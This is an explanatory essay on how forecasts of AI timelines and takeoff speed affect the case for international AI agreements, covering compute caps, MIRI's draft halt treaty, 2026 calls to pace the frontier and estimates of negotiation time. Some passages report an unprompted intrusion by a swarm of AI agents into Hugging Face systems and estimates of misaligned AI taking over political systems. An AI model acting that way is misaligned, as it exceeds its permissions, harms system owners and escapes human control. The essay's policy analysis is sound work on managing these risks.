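# How AI Timelines and Takeoff Speed Change the Case for International Agreements

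## Timelines, takeoff speed and what an agreement would have to do

Proposals for international agreements on advanced AI range from a hotline for reporting accidents to a verified halt on training stronger systems. How people judge these proposals depends heavily on their forecasts of AI timelines and takeoff speed. An AI timeline is the expected time until AI reaches a stated level of capability. Takeoff speed is how fast AI's capabilities, or its effects on the world, grow after that.

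Forecasts of AI timelines and takeoff speed don't determine a position on international agreements in any obvious way. Two people might both expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as skilled humans, within three years. One concludes that governments should open treaty talks this month, and the other that talks are a waste of effort because states will not negotiate, ratify and police anything serious in three years. They may disagree about what happens after AGI arrives. If it turns into something vastly stronger within months, governments have only about three years to act, but they have longer if that takes another decade. Or the two people may disagree about what diplomacy can achieve, which AI forecasts can't settle.

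### What a timeline measures

A forecast date means little unless the forecaster defines the milestone. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition Ajeya Cotra discusses in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, sets the threshold at outperforming the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Cotra thinks the term is so easy to water down that she prefers a different milestone, a population of AI systems and robots that could maintain and copy itself if every human died. She thinks this could exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten, and she suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find that forecast absurd.

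Small changes in the wording of a survey question move AI forecasts by decades. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the nonprofit forecasting group AI Futures Project, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for machines that can fully automate every occupation. Machines of the first kind should be able to do most of what the second kind does, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had not thought hard about either question.

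The AI Futures Project therefore forecasts a series of narrower milestones. An automated coder can replace a leading AI company's entire programming staff. A superhuman AI researcher can automate all AI research, making human researchers obsolete. Superintelligence is, loosely, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The project defines it numerically as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

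Forecasts span a wide range of dates even when the milestone is precisely defined. In AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Brendan Halstead gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The dates are also sensitive to modelling assumptions. The project's 2025 model extrapolated from the trend in the length of task that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one parameter, which governs whether the trend grows faster than exponentially, could move the predicted date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project now gives more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

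The dates in that update assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. That is the right kind of forecast for judging an agreement. If a forecaster lengthens a timeline because they expect a treaty, nobody can use the longer timeline to argue that the treaty is unnecessary.

### Three yardsticks for takeoff

The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish two meanings of takeoff speed: how quickly AI itself improves around the human level, and how quickly its impact on the world grows. The oldest measure, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is of the first kind. He called the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* recounts that he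 thought a slow takeoff reasonably safe because humanity would have time to coordinate. Most writers now call a takeoff of several months fast.

The length of takeoff depends on the milestone from which it is measured. METR measures from the superhuman AI researcher. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project used an earlier milestone, the automated coder, when he gave a 30% chance of superintelligence within one year and 60% within three. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* starts earlier still, at AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. Someone who calls today's chatbots AGI will report a timeline of zero and a long takeoff, but can expect the same future as someone who reports a five-year timeline and a short takeoff.

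Forecasts of a fast takeoff usually rest on an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on *b*, the ratio of the time each doubling of research speed takes to the time the previous one took. If the first doubling takes six months and *b* is 0.7, all later doublings would fit into the following 14 months if no physical limit intervened. If *b* is 1.2, the doublings take 6 months, then 7.2, then 8.6, and the loop slows down unless computing power increases. With Lifland's settings, the AI Futures Project got a median *b* of 1.2 from improvements in AI's research judgement alone, but *b* was below 1 in 38% of simulations, so it remains very uncertain whether the loop would keep accelerating. The 2026 update made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower by including the time developers need to retrain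 a model with each new method.

The second yardstick is economic output. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 that a takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within one year. Working for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, looked for past periods in which output doubled in some number of years without having earlier doubled in four times as many. He found two apparent cases, both before 3,000 BC, when data are sparse. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore have almost no precedent, though machines that do research also have almost none.

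Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated in writing whether this test captures the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden takeoff, thinks world output will stay on its ordinary path until an AI system ends human control, because regulation and habit will keep the economy on trend while laboratories advance quickly. He therefore expects growth figures to show no sign of the takeoff in advance.

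Cotra uses a third measure, the speed of progress in physical technology such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. In Planned Obsolescence she supposes that AI automates all the intellectual work of scientists in these fields in 2028, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would then bring. On the fast view, software improves itself for some months while physical technology barely changes, and the resulting superintelligence then makes centuries of technological progress in months or less. On the slow view, the feedback loop also needs automated factories and chip plants, so progress speeds up more gradually, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect hardly any acceleration.

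These measures can classify the same future differently. Suppose a company builds AGI in January 2029 and superintelligence by October. Power stations and chip plants still take years to build, so world output grows 4% in 2029, doubles between 2030 and 2034, and only afterwards doubles within a single year. This takeoff is fast when measured by the time from AGI to superintelligence, but slow by Christiano's test. In this scenario, a treaty's emergency clause triggered by abnormal economic growth would take effect only after superintelligence existed.

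*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out that people often say "slow" when they mean smooth, and that a smooth takeoff can be over sooner than an abrupt one. A smooth takeoff does help governments, because it gives them weaker systems to learn from. But what diplomats can do depends on how much time they have, so in the four combinations below, "fast" means less than about a year from AGI to superintelligence.

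### From a hotline to a halt

The time an agreement needs depends on what it requires of its parties. An incident hotline lets one government warn another that an AI system has escaped control, before the other side mistakes the damage for a deliberate attack. It doesn't restrict research and needs almost no checking. Shared testing standards are more demanding, because developers in each country must test for the same dangerous abilities before release, and each side needs some reason to believe the other's results.

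OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power behind new models, and that major governments should have insight into large training runs. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes much further. It recommends a verified slowdown, called Plan A, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a joint regulatory regime as central to the plan. Even with the slowdown, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, growth in the scenario roughly doubles each year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's researchers believe people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is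 ready.

The strictest option is a halt with no fixed end date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have the United States and China lead a halt to progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely. The draft acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would bear costs.

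A binding agreement of any ambition passes through five stages.

1. Awareness: enough officials come to believe in the danger to spend political effort on it.
2. Negotiation: states settle which activities to restrict and what counts as a breach.
3. Signature: governments endorse a text, which for most treaties does not yet bind them.
4. Entry into force: enough states ratify the text. In the United States a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.
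5. Working verification: each party can actually check the others, because the inspectors, records and instruments exist.

A hotline can skip most of these stages, but a halt can't. A signed halt that nobody can check may be worse than none, because the honest party would stop while the other continued. For a halt, the fifth stage therefore has to end before the point of no return, after which an agreement can no longer meaningfully reduce the risk.

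Suppose talks begin in 2027 and verification is working by 2031. Four years would be quick for a major arms treaty. If AGI arrives in 2029 and superintelligence the same year, verification starts two years after the superintelligence it was meant to prevent. If AGI arrives in 2029 but superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2036, the treaty has five years to be useful. If AGI arrives in 2040, the treaty is ready nine years before it, whatever the takeoff speed.

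### Training compute, and why proposals limit it

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the training compute of notable frontier models has grown by about 4.5 times a year since 2010, although the uncertainty range for 2022 to 2024 is 1.5 to 11.8 times a year. Larger training runs have produced better models, so limiting the size of a run also roughly limits capability.

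It is also something outsiders have a chance of checking. Buteau writes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* that Plan A assumes the most dangerous progress depends on large data centres, scarce high-end chips and visible industry. Inspectors can count chips, unlike ideas. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft accordingly sets its limits in FLOP and relies on tracking AI chips to enforce them.

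A fixed compute cap becomes looser over time, however, because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to roughly a third each year. After three years, a run just under the cap could match one that would have needed 27 times as much compute at the start. Researchers call compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms "effective compute". Improvements after the main training run add perhaps another factor of three a year. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project was calling the idea that training compute alone determines capability "increasingly fraught". A lasting agreement would have to lower its thresholds over time or also restrict research, which is far harder to monitor than compute.

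### The four combinations

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline** | Verification has to work before AGI arrives, which leaves room only for something simple, started at once. | States can sign a modest agreement now and tighten it during the takeoff, with AGI-level systems in plain view. |
| **Long timeline** | States have years to negotiate but may see little in that time to persuade them, and must finish before the takeoff starts. | States can try out national rules first and negotiate later on better evidence. |

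The four combinations of short or long timelines with slow or fast takeoff are not equally likely, and sources disagree about which go together. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) expects short timelines to come with fast takeoffs. It argues that AI will probably automate the quickest feedback loops, those in software, before the slower ones in chip design and production, and that if each improvement is hard to get, both AGI and the steps beyond it take longer. *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that shorter timelines make a slow takeoff more likely, because the world has had less time to accumulate chips that a new method could exploit at once. It calls short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest of the four combinations. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* grants that a long timeline with a slow takeoff would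 be better still, but bases its case for short timelines on coordination being easier now, while there are only a handful of leading laboratories.

The simulations give some support to Forethought's view. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 model, 17% of all runs had a *b* of 0.7 or lower, compared with 35% of the runs in which AI overtook the best human programmers in 2027. But the modellers built part of that correlation in by hand, and Kokotajlo doubts it, for much the same reason OpenAI gave about accumulated chips. The question is still open, which is a problem for any treaty plan that relies on a short timeline and a slow takeoff occurring together.

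### When a forecast is a crux

A belief is a crux for someone if changing it would change their position. One contributor to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a view about economic bottlenecks as a crux, saying that without it they would think a slow takeoff was likely. People can hold a belief firmly and argue for it at length without it being a crux.

We can test whether a belief is a crux by changing it and holding the others fixed. For example, we could ask the treaty sceptic from the opening to suppose that ten years will separate AGI from superintelligence. If they would then back negotiations, takeoff speed is a crux for them, as Cotra suspects it is for much of the wider dispute over AI risk. If they answer that China would cheat on any timetable, their crux is verification, and more argument about dates won't change their mind. A forecast can also be a crux under one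 assumption but not another. For someone who would support a treaty given any slow takeoff, whether AGI comes in 2029 or 2040 could affect that decision only if takeoff is fast.

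## The argument that short timelines make an agreement urgent

Many people who expect dangerous AI within a few years conclude that governments should start negotiating now. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI that could cause a global catastrophe may arrive within years.
2. No company or state can remove the risk by holding back alone.
3. An international agreement could remove the risk, or at least greatly reduce it.
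4. Each year of delay makes an agreement harder to reach or to enforce.

Most of the urgency comes from the claim about delay. Without that claim, a government could accept the rest of the argument and still wait, because evidence about the danger improves each year and a treaty that took effect shortly before the point of no return would protect people as well as one that took effect five years earlier.

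### A treaty text built on the argument

The fullest statement of the argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which combines a case for a halt with the articles of a possible treaty. They believe developers are not on track to solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend.

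They want the halt to begin earlier, before anyone builds AGI that could automate AI research, because an intelligence explosion might then take only months or a few years. They cite independent experts whose median dates for that automation run from 2028 to 2033, but their case doesn't depend on those dates. Nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, so they would set limits well below the level at which they expect danger. They also think a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the costs of a halt.

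The United States and China would run the agreement through a two-member Executive Council. The council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the technical body that organises inspections. Other states would join without a seat on the council at first, though it could expand. Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that it could change the rules quickly. In an emergency the head of the technical body could tighten a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

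The limits on training have several tiers:

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Developers need no approval. |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers report the run in advance and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing. |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | States ban it, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology. |
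| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | States ban it. |

The ban would limit training compute to less than some developers had already used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models, many of which anyone can download, but the limit on further training would stop developers from making large improvements to them. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent because its limits forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of existing warships.

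To enforce the limits, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips widely used for AI) would have to move to a declared and monitored site within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would come near the limit. A group of that size takes about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, so it would need roughly two years to reach the banned 10²⁴.

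The draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes cheating easier to hide. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but a limit on computation alone would let capabilities keep growing through better algorithms. Governments would check compliance by gathering intelligence, interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. The thousands or tens of thousands of people they would have to watch are few enough to track, since few others have the skills, but a researcher could still keep an idea quiet in an interview.

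The halt would be phased in and might last decades. Members would use export controls and sanctions to put pressure on states that stayed outside the agreement, and could go further by disrupting a project heading for superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues also argue against waiting to pause until later. Before anyone has trained a dangerous system, an agreement can concentrate on large training runs. Afterwards, it also has to control who runs the system and on which chips, and that requires much more intrusive inspection. If the system can do AI research, it may find more efficient algorithms that make up for the limits on hardware. While governments wait, chips also spread to more places, and states that come to see AI as a strategic asset may build secret facilities.

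### How delay weakens a limit on computation

The effect of better algorithms is the easiest part of this argument to calculate. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls by a factor of *rᵗ* over *t* years. Over five years, that factor is 3⁵, or 243, at the threefold annual rate that Scher and colleagues cite, and 6⁵, or about 7,800, at a sixfold rate.

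Take a dangerous capability that a developer could produce today only with 100,000 H100s running for three months. With the same three months, the number of chips would fall like this:

| Years from now | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 17,000 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 460 |
| 5 | 410 | 13 |

At 2025 prices the first cluster costs about $3 billion, and its owner can hardly hide its electricity use. After five years at the threefold rate, the chips cost about $13 million and could sit in an ordinary commercial building. At the sixfold rate they cost about $400,000, and there are too few of them for the draft's rules to require anyone to declare them. Inspectors who look for large data centres would then miss the project even if they found every one.

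A treaty could lower its limits to keep up, but they would soon affect ordinary users. To give the same protection after five years of threefold annual gains, the monitoring threshold would have to fall from 10²² to about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 at full speed can perform in half a day. Scher and colleagues accept that if the trend continued, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

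The research ban is meant to stop this erosion once the treaty is in force, but it can't undo earlier erosion because researchers don't forget published methods. This is the strongest reason to think that the same agreement would achieve less in 2032 than in 2027, even if dangerous AI arrives in neither year.

The rate is very uncertain. The threefold figure covers gains in the main training run. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that improvements made after that run add perhaps another threefold a year, which would bring the total to ninefold if both kinds of gain count. Five years at that rate would cut the requirement about 59,000-fold, and two chips would replace the 100,000. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design underlying modern language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that could leave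 a treaty's limits out of date with little warning. The rate could also fall, particularly if researchers need ever larger experiments to find new savings. In that case, a cap on computing power would slow the search as well.

How soon the erosion matters depends on how far away the dangerous capability is. Suppose superintelligence would take 10²⁹ FLOP with today's methods. Threefold gains each year would reduce that to about 4 × 10²⁶ after five years, which would still require nearly 50,000 H100s running at full speed for 100 days. Inspectors could find that many chips. The claim about delay is therefore strongest for people who already hold short timelines. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is far beyond present systems can accept the whole calculation and see no need to hurry.

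### The 2026 calls to slow down

When MIRI published its draft, it wrote that the political will for it did not exist. Within a year, senior people at the companies building frontier AI were asking governments to prepare for a slowdown, though a much milder one than MIRI had proposed.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement released in July 2026, listed 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies as signers in one early version. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signers asked the US government to support international work on the technical methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted society to have the option of slowing development, but did not ask any government to slow it yet.

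Their forecast is about takeoff speed as much as timelines. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that nobody can say exactly how much this will accelerate progress, and that there is a real risk that capabilities will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. OpenAI was more tentative, writing in a response quoted in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* that AI progress might "at some point in the future" become so fast that the world would have to pace it.

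Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, were less persuaded by the forecast but agreed about preparing. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they find evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but think it less clear how much this would accelerate capabilities or how severe the risks would be. They aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, but they want the United States to develop verification technology and prepare the diplomacy now, because a government that decides to slow AI later won't be able to do it well without them. By their reasoning, preparation is urgent even without much confidence in a short timeline, as long as preparing takes few resources.

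Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also cited an attack in July, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

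He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same continuing access that an employee has. Anthropic committed to do this on its own, and he wanted governments to require it of its competitors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted companies to set standards voluntarily in the meantime because laws take time to pass and AI is moving quickly.

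Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year pause might not be enough. Their forecasts of when danger arrives are close, so the gap between one or two years and several decades comes mainly from how hard each side expects alignment to be. In a follow-up that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and repeated his belief that developers can build AI safely. But he proposed that American law limit the speed of AI development to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors on their own.

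Amodei also gives a reason to doubt that an earlier slowdown is always better. He thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, and researchers could have learned little from them about how stronger models would misbehave. He thinks current models are worth studying. If he is right, a government that can slow development for only a year or two should do so late, though MIRI would reply that nobody can tell how long it is safe to wait.

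In the year after MIRI's draft, algorithms and chips continued to improve, which makes a limit harder to enforce. But the employees' letter also appeared and, as Amodei notes, the White House took steps to set up an incident hotline with China, so an agreement of some kind became easier to reach. The claim that each year of delay makes an agreement harder is therefore better supported for enforcement than for negotiation. Proponents can still say that officials should design the inspections and build the instruments before there is political will for an agreement, since neither task depends on it.

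### Who has to agree

The claim that nobody can remove the risk alone is easiest to defend for companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among AI developers that progress may soon need to slow and that no laboratory can realistically slow down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. A national government can end that dilemma among its own companies by requiring them all to slow down. The US government has already held back individual models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6.

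Whether the United States also needs other governments depends on how far ahead it is when dangerous AI comes into reach. Forethought, in what its researchers describe as a rough note, considers three dates for the full automation of AI research:

- **End of 2027:** one of today's leading American companies very likely gets there first.
- **End of 2035:** the leader is probably still American, but there is a substantial possibility that it is Chinese, especially if China can make advanced chips without foreign suppliers.
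- **End of 2045:** the United States and China are about equally likely to lead.

On the shortest of these timelines, few parties need to agree. American law reaches the leading companies, and the United States and its allies control the supply of advanced chips, which they can offer or withhold in negotiations. By 2045 China might lead with its own chips, other companies might have replaced today's leaders, and the United States would have less to bargain with. This supports negotiating early. But if only American companies are close to building dangerous AI, American law might be enough without a treaty. *America First*, a newsletter post prompted partly by the July letter, asks whether the United States could control the pace of AI on its own, given that the need for coordination rests on the idea that China might otherwise overtake it.

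On a simple model, a country that slows down alone can delay the frontier by about the length of its lead before a rival overtakes it. Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind and continue at the current pace while American developers halve theirs. After 14 months, the Americans have made seven months' worth of progress and the Chinese have caught up, so American systems are seven months later than they would have been. A gentler slowdown takes longer to use up the lead, but the total delay is the same. MIRI's draft gives a similar figure of around six months for an American pause.

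In the model, Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this. It estimates that Chinese developers are about 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. They learn partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They also benefit from methods that American companies have already tested and from training material that gets cheaper after a few months. If American developers slow down, Chinese developers will have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American companies would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, so the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China.

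If the lead is really 13 to 14 months, the United States could get about the one year at the low end of Amodei's "extra year or two" without China's cooperation, but not two years, and certainly not a halt of decades. The lead may be shorter in the abilities that matter most here. ChinaTalk finds that Chinese models come closest to American ones in autonomous coding, which an AI system needs to help build its successor.

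So whether a state can remove the risk alone depends on how much time alignment and other safety work need. If a few months are enough, the United States can act first and negotiate afterwards, but if the work takes several years, China has to take part. Even China's participation might not be enough, since Scher and colleagues expect that without worldwide enforcement, the next developer would catch up with a halted United States and China in perhaps a couple of years.

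A small number of parties doesn't guarantee an easy negotiation either. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington would have to use threats to get a mutual one. That is a serious problem for Amodei's plan, which combines talks with Beijing and continued controls on its access to chips. Beijing would have more reason to sign MIRI's treaty, because its ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP applies equally to both countries and would gradually make the American lead worthless. Losing that lead would also give Washington less reason to sign.

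## The argument that short timelines make an agreement futile

Other people expect dangerous AI just as soon as MIRI does and conclude that a treaty is a waste of effort, because governments couldn't finish one before it stopped being useful. Their argument comes down to an inequality. An agreement helps only if

*N* + *E* < *W*

*N* is the time governments need to reach a signed agreement once they are seriously alarmed. *E* is the time from signature to working enforcement. *W* is the response window, the time from that same alarm to the point of no return.

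Oliver Guest, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, called that moment a "risk awareness moment" in his 2023 report *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*. He defined it as the point after which concern about extreme AI risks is high enough that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. An accident, an influential speech, or years of slowly growing worry could bring it about. Guest thought it about 90% likely that a strict agreement on AI training would need such a moment among policy elites in the United States or China, and 60% likely that it would need one among the general public in at least one of the two countries.

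A short timeline limits the response window. If the point of no return comes at the end of 2029 and governments become alarmed at the end of 2027, they have two years to respond. If they become alarmed a year earlier, they have three. A long timeline allows a longer window, but the window can still be short. If nothing alarms governments until 2044 and the point of no return comes in 2045, they have one year, even though they could have been talking for two decades.

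Anyone who calls an agreement futile therefore has to believe that governments won't negotiate seriously until something alarms them, that reaching a working agreement will then take several years, and that the point of no return will arrive before they reach one, whatever anyone does in the meantime.

### How long negotiations take

Guest tried to estimate how long the United States, its allies and China would take to negotiate an agreement prohibiting training runs that are likely to produce powerful misaligned AI. States would enforce it with monitoring mechanisms on chips, inspections of data centres, and restrictions on chip exports to countries outside the agreement. He started with how long states had taken to negotiate five kinds of past agreement, and weighted each kind by how closely he thought it resembled this one.

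| Past agreements | Mean time (years) | Weight | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia | 3.4 | 10% | Start of formal talks to signature |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 3.9 | 20% | Start of formal talks to signature |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements of richer states | 9.4 | 20% | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to entry into force |
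| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 2.9 | 20% | First written proposal to signature |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 3.2 | 30% | First written proposal to signature |

The weighted average is about 4.5 years. It falls to about 3.3 years without the safeguards agreements, which make up a fifth of the weight.

The safeguards agreements should be treated separately because they come after the treaty itself. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and each then makes its own agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency so that inspectors can check. The 9.4 years therefore measure how long states took to set up inspections after accepting the treaty's main terms, so that delay belongs under enforcement in the inequality.

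Counting the time until inspections begin doesn't help the case for a treaty, because 3.3 years of negotiation plus 9.4 years of waiting for inspections comes to almost 13 years. That is probably too pessimistic for AI, since a country with no weapons programme had little reason to hurry, while a frightened government would have a strong one. Still, it is a reason not to assume that inspections would soon follow a signature.

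The other figures have weaknesses too. SALT I, the first agreement to limit the superpowers' strategic nuclear weapons, appears in two of the rows, and the great-power security agreements are a subset of the multilateral ones. As Guest acknowledges, the five rows therefore contain less independent evidence than they seem to. The times for nuclear arms control also exclude any progress diplomats made before formal talks began. The averages cover only completed agreements, so they leave out talks that collapsed.

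Guest then adjusted the average to four years, with a 90% interval of two to eight. His main reason was that officials who fear a catastrophe will work faster than those who negotiated most of these agreements. He limited this adjustment because frightened officials might also delay committing until they learn which measures work best. He thought that language models might speed up the talks by finding compromises, and that work done in advance might save a little time. But the talks might also take longer because AI is somewhat harder to verify than nuclear weapons, and international agreements seem to have become rarer since the Cold War. He also counted from the risk awareness moment rather than the start of formal talks, which probably adds some months.

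### The chance of finishing in time

The four-year estimate applies only if states negotiate seriously, by which Guest meant that the talks would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe or the point of no return came first. He put the chance of such negotiations at about 40%. He gave a 60% chance that the United States and some allies would informally agree on what they wanted and, if they did, a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow.

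Even the 40% applies only if policy elites and the general public in both countries have already had a risk awareness moment and advocates are pushing hard. Guest took pushing hard to mean at least ten people of middling seniority working full-time, mainly on making the agreement more likely, in a field willing to use up some of its credibility on the effort. He based these figures on judgement because he could find no good data on how often states conclude proposed agreements.

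Guest didn't estimate how long the response window would be, so he never calculated the chance of finishing negotiations inside it. His interval for negotiating time lets us calculate that chance for any given window. The probabilities below are calculated from his estimates and are not his own forecasts. They assume that negotiating time follows a lognormal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of slow cases, which is roughly what he had in mind. The median is four years, with 5% of cases taking less than two years and 5% more than eight.

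| Response window | Chance of signature in time, given serious negotiations | Multiplied by Guest's 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5% | 2% |
| 3 years | 25% | 10% |
| 4 years | 50% | 20% |
| 5 years | 70% | 28% |
| 8 years | 95% | 38% |

The last column gives the chance of a signed agreement if both of Guest's conditions hold (elites and publics in both countries are already alarmed, and advocates push hard) and the window really is that long. Someone who thinks there is only an even chance of meeting those conditions, and no chance of an agreement otherwise, would halve the figures.

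The table also covers only the time until an agreement is signed. Guest thought it 70% likely that, within six months of signing, the agreement would be fully in force or states would be informally following most of it. Reserving six months for this cuts the chance of finishing serious negotiations in time from 50% to 38% for a four-year window, and from 25% to 13% for a three-year one. Guest's estimate leaves a 30% chance that implementation would take longer.

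The chance of success rises steeply as the window grows from two years to five, so people who disagree modestly about the window can reach opposite conclusions. Someone who expects two years will reasonably call a treaty hopeless, while someone who expects five will think serious talks more likely than not to succeed. The chance also depends on the estimate of negotiating time. If the median negotiating time were 3.3 years, the average without the safeguards agreements, the chance for a three-year window would be about 41% instead of 25%.

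Nobody knows how long the window will be, and that uncertainty favours trying. Suppose someone is 70% confident that it will be two years but thinks there is a 30% chance that it will be eight. The chance that serious negotiations finish in time is then about 32%, nearly all of it from the eight-year case. Multiplying by Guest's 40% gives 13%. This person should expect work on a treaty to succeed mainly if they are wrong about the short window, but they should still think it can succeed.

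Whether a chance of around 10% is worth pursuing depends on what else people could do with the same effort. Guest estimated that a real push for the agreement would occupy 20 to 30 people, when only about 100 worked in the part of AI governance he was advising. He recommended that an average of about eight people work on it over the following two years, mostly doing research and developing concrete proposals, unless an exceptional opportunity arose. So he thought campaigning for an agreement was premature in 2023, but he didn't consider the project futile.

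### An estimate that relied on long timelines

A follow-up report, also from 2023, addressed the question that Guest had left open, but only for policy elites. It estimated a 44% chance that a risk awareness moment was already under way in the United States and a little over 50% for China. If one was not already under way, it estimated a 60% chance of one by 2026.

For the other end of the window, the follow-up counted from transformative AI, which it defined as AI that could push world economic growth above 20% a year. It considered three ways in which an agreement on training could become useless:

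- AI might become so efficient that control over chips no longer mattered. The report gave this a 20–40% chance, at around the time of transformative AI.
- A misaligned AI might take over political systems within a year of transformative AI arriving. It gave this a chance of more than 80%.
- The economy might come to depend so heavily on AI that governments could no longer restrict it. It gave this a 60–80% chance, about two years before transformative AI.

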